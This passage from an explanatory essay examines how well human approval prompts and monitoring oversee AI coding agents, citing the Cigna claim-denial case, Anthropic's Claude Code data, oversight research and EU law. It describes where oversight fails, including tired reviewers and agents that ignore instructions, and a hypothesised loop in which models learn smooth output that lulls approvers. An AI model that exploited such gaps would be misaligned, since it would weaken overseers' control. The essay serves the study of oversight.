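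Even a weak check can be worthwhile if it sometimes stops a rare but very harmful action. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to change a live database would do $1 million of damage, and that a person refuses 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Each prompt then prevents an average of $13.60 in damage. At $100 an hour, 33.2 seconds of the person's time costs 92 cents, so the prompt is worth showing even if the person also refuses a fair number of harmless requests by mistake. If only one request in a million were that harmful, the prompt would prevent an average of 14 cents in damage and wouldn't be worth the person's time.

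Human approval is worth less if an automated reviewer already checks the requests. In 1,053 cases, the testers caught only six that auto mode missed. On the same assumptions, those extra catches are worth 57 cents per prompt, which is less than the prompt costs. To justify that cost, a person would have to be much better than the testers at catching what the automated reviewer misses.

Requiring approval keeps an action from running while nobody is there, even if the person who approves it isn't attentive. For example, an agent that must ask before making a payment can't empty an account overnight while everyone is asleep.

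Finally, an approval identifies someone who accepts responsibility. One of the developers interviewed reads and approves every line an agent writes because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer's knowledge of the code. An approval provides much less accountability if the person giving it hasn't reviewed the work.

### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software checked whether the test or treatment was on a list the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that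 signing 50 took ten seconds.

The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That is about 100 hours in total. At 33.2 seconds each, the same claims would have taken nearly 2,800 hours.

One patient, a physician, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only 5% of people to appeal this kind of denial, so most mistakes would never have been discovered. The records don't show how many denials were wrong.

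Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received care.

The doctors' signatures seem to have made more denials possible. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than that.

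The courts have not settled the matter. In 2025, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit against Cigna proceed because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

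Cigna's doctors had the training to judge a claim, and the patient's file would have given them more information. They lacked time, and their employer had little reason to give them more of it. An agent's user may lack the training and the information as well as the time.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators who took much of the blame for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots who took much of it for the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

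A log of approvals can have the same effect. If someone allows `python3 setup.py` and the script deletes their employer's data, the log records their approval, although the prompt never showed what the script would do. Blaming the user is fair only if their approval was meaningful. Otherwise, more of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the process.

In 2022, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter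 similarly complains that many people stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a human is checking it.

False assurance can easily cancel the benefit of a weak reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, and their presence persuades a company to give the agent more access. If the agent then attempts 16% more harmful actions, as much harm gets through as with no reviewer. With a catch rate of 75.8%, attempts would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against organisations that rely on reviewers without measuring how much they catch.

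### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at overseeing agents as they use them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

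The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired user may approve anything that reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and easy-to-skim plans, and these make later users less careful.

This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Some of its evidence is only distantly related to agent approvals, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a more relevant experiment, in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their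 initial advantage disappeared. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

Mitchell and her co-authors propose more than 20 remedies in six groups. Researchers have tested some of them, mostly in other settings:

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; explain what an approval rests on | Other forms of friction, such as a short delay or retyping, helped people spot a suspicious plugin |
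| Choice of decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related actions together | Mixed: checkpoints saved time, but people missed flawed plans and wrote weak rules |
| Monitoring | Plant known errors; track review times | Planted targets modestly improved detection in image searches |
| Training | Practise the task without AI; learn to notice fatigue | Little direct evidence for agent users |
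| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | A flight-simulation experiment supports one form of rotation |
| Roles | Choose competent reviewers who don't benefit from approving | Little direct evidence for agent users |

In a 1996 flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures after they handed it back. Agent users might also benefit from doing some of the work themselves, though judging a shell command is very different from watching engine gauges.

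Two of the remedies are new in this paper and untested. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewer tires, which could reveal the feedback loop.

Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who must spend ten seconds on each prompt can wait ten seconds without reading the prompt. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance on AI, so companies may be reluctant to adopt them.

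Using a reviewer who has nothing to gain also has a drawback. It rules out the agent's user, who has a reason to approve quickly but knows best what the task was for.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A coding agent that fixes a login test wouldn't normally qualify.

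The duty isn't yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the timetable. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

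Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and detect problems, "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Other provisions cover overriding or stopping the system.

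Being aware of a bias may not reduce it much. People still missed 31% of rare targets despite Fleck and Mitroff's warning. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That should help more than awareness alone, if regulators ask for evidence that the oversight works.

Article 14 does not contain a general requirement that people approve every action. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

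Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Guidelines from EU data-protection authorities say an organisation can't avoid this rule by adding a token human. Oversight must be meaningful, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would almost certainly not meet this standard.

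Putting a person at the last step is not always enough either. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people must then generally be able to ask for a human to intervene. The rule concerns decisions about people, so it would apply to an agent that rejects loan applications by itself but not to one that installs a software package.

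Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on approval prompts supports it. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic bases its argument partly on how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. New users run roughly 20% of sessions without manual approval, and experienced users run over 40% that way. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent.

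The rise in interruptions could come entirely from greater use of automatic approval, so it doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, but someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. If both kinds of session average the same number of turns, an increase in automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watched more closely. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

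An interruption rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate. People commonly interrupted to supply context or corrections, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although the list is incomplete. Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

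Even when someone is watching, a command can delete a database before they reach the stop button. Half of all turns in Anthropic's data lasted less than about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for most people to look away. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, which makes sense because a stop button helps only if someone notices a reason to press it.

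The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggest that few people watch closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers do | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Restrict the agent and write standing instructions | Some rely on the defaults, and agents don't always follow instructions |
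| Joint planning | Draft a plan and divide the task into small parts | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | Read logs or reasoning and stop the agent if necessary | Developers rarely do it, and corrections midway often fail |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes and run tests | The code is unfamiliar, and each fix needs another review |

Most of the developers never actively followed the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent after it went off course didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, so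 habits may now be different.

These developers put most of their effort into preparation and final review. They matched that effort to the stakes, reading every line in important systems and letting agents run freely on prototypes. But reviewing everything afterwards is often unrealistic. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reviewing one week's code at 200 lines an hour would take 50 to 100 hours.

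Developers therefore rely on shortcuts. Some treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, or assume that the agent followed its plan, though neither is reliable. They also tend to trust the agent most on subjects they know least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding it "looked legit".

When a person can test and undo the work, watching and reviewing it may well be a better use of attention than answering prompts. Anthropic warns that the shift from answering prompts to watching and reviewing may be slower or look different in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also didn't measure how many harmful actions ran before someone interrupted, so its data can't show whether experienced users prevent more harm.

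The data also come from a time when new users of Claude Code normally began by approving each action. Many now start in auto mode. If approving actions one at a time helped experienced users learn when to interrupt, newcomers may need another way to learn this.
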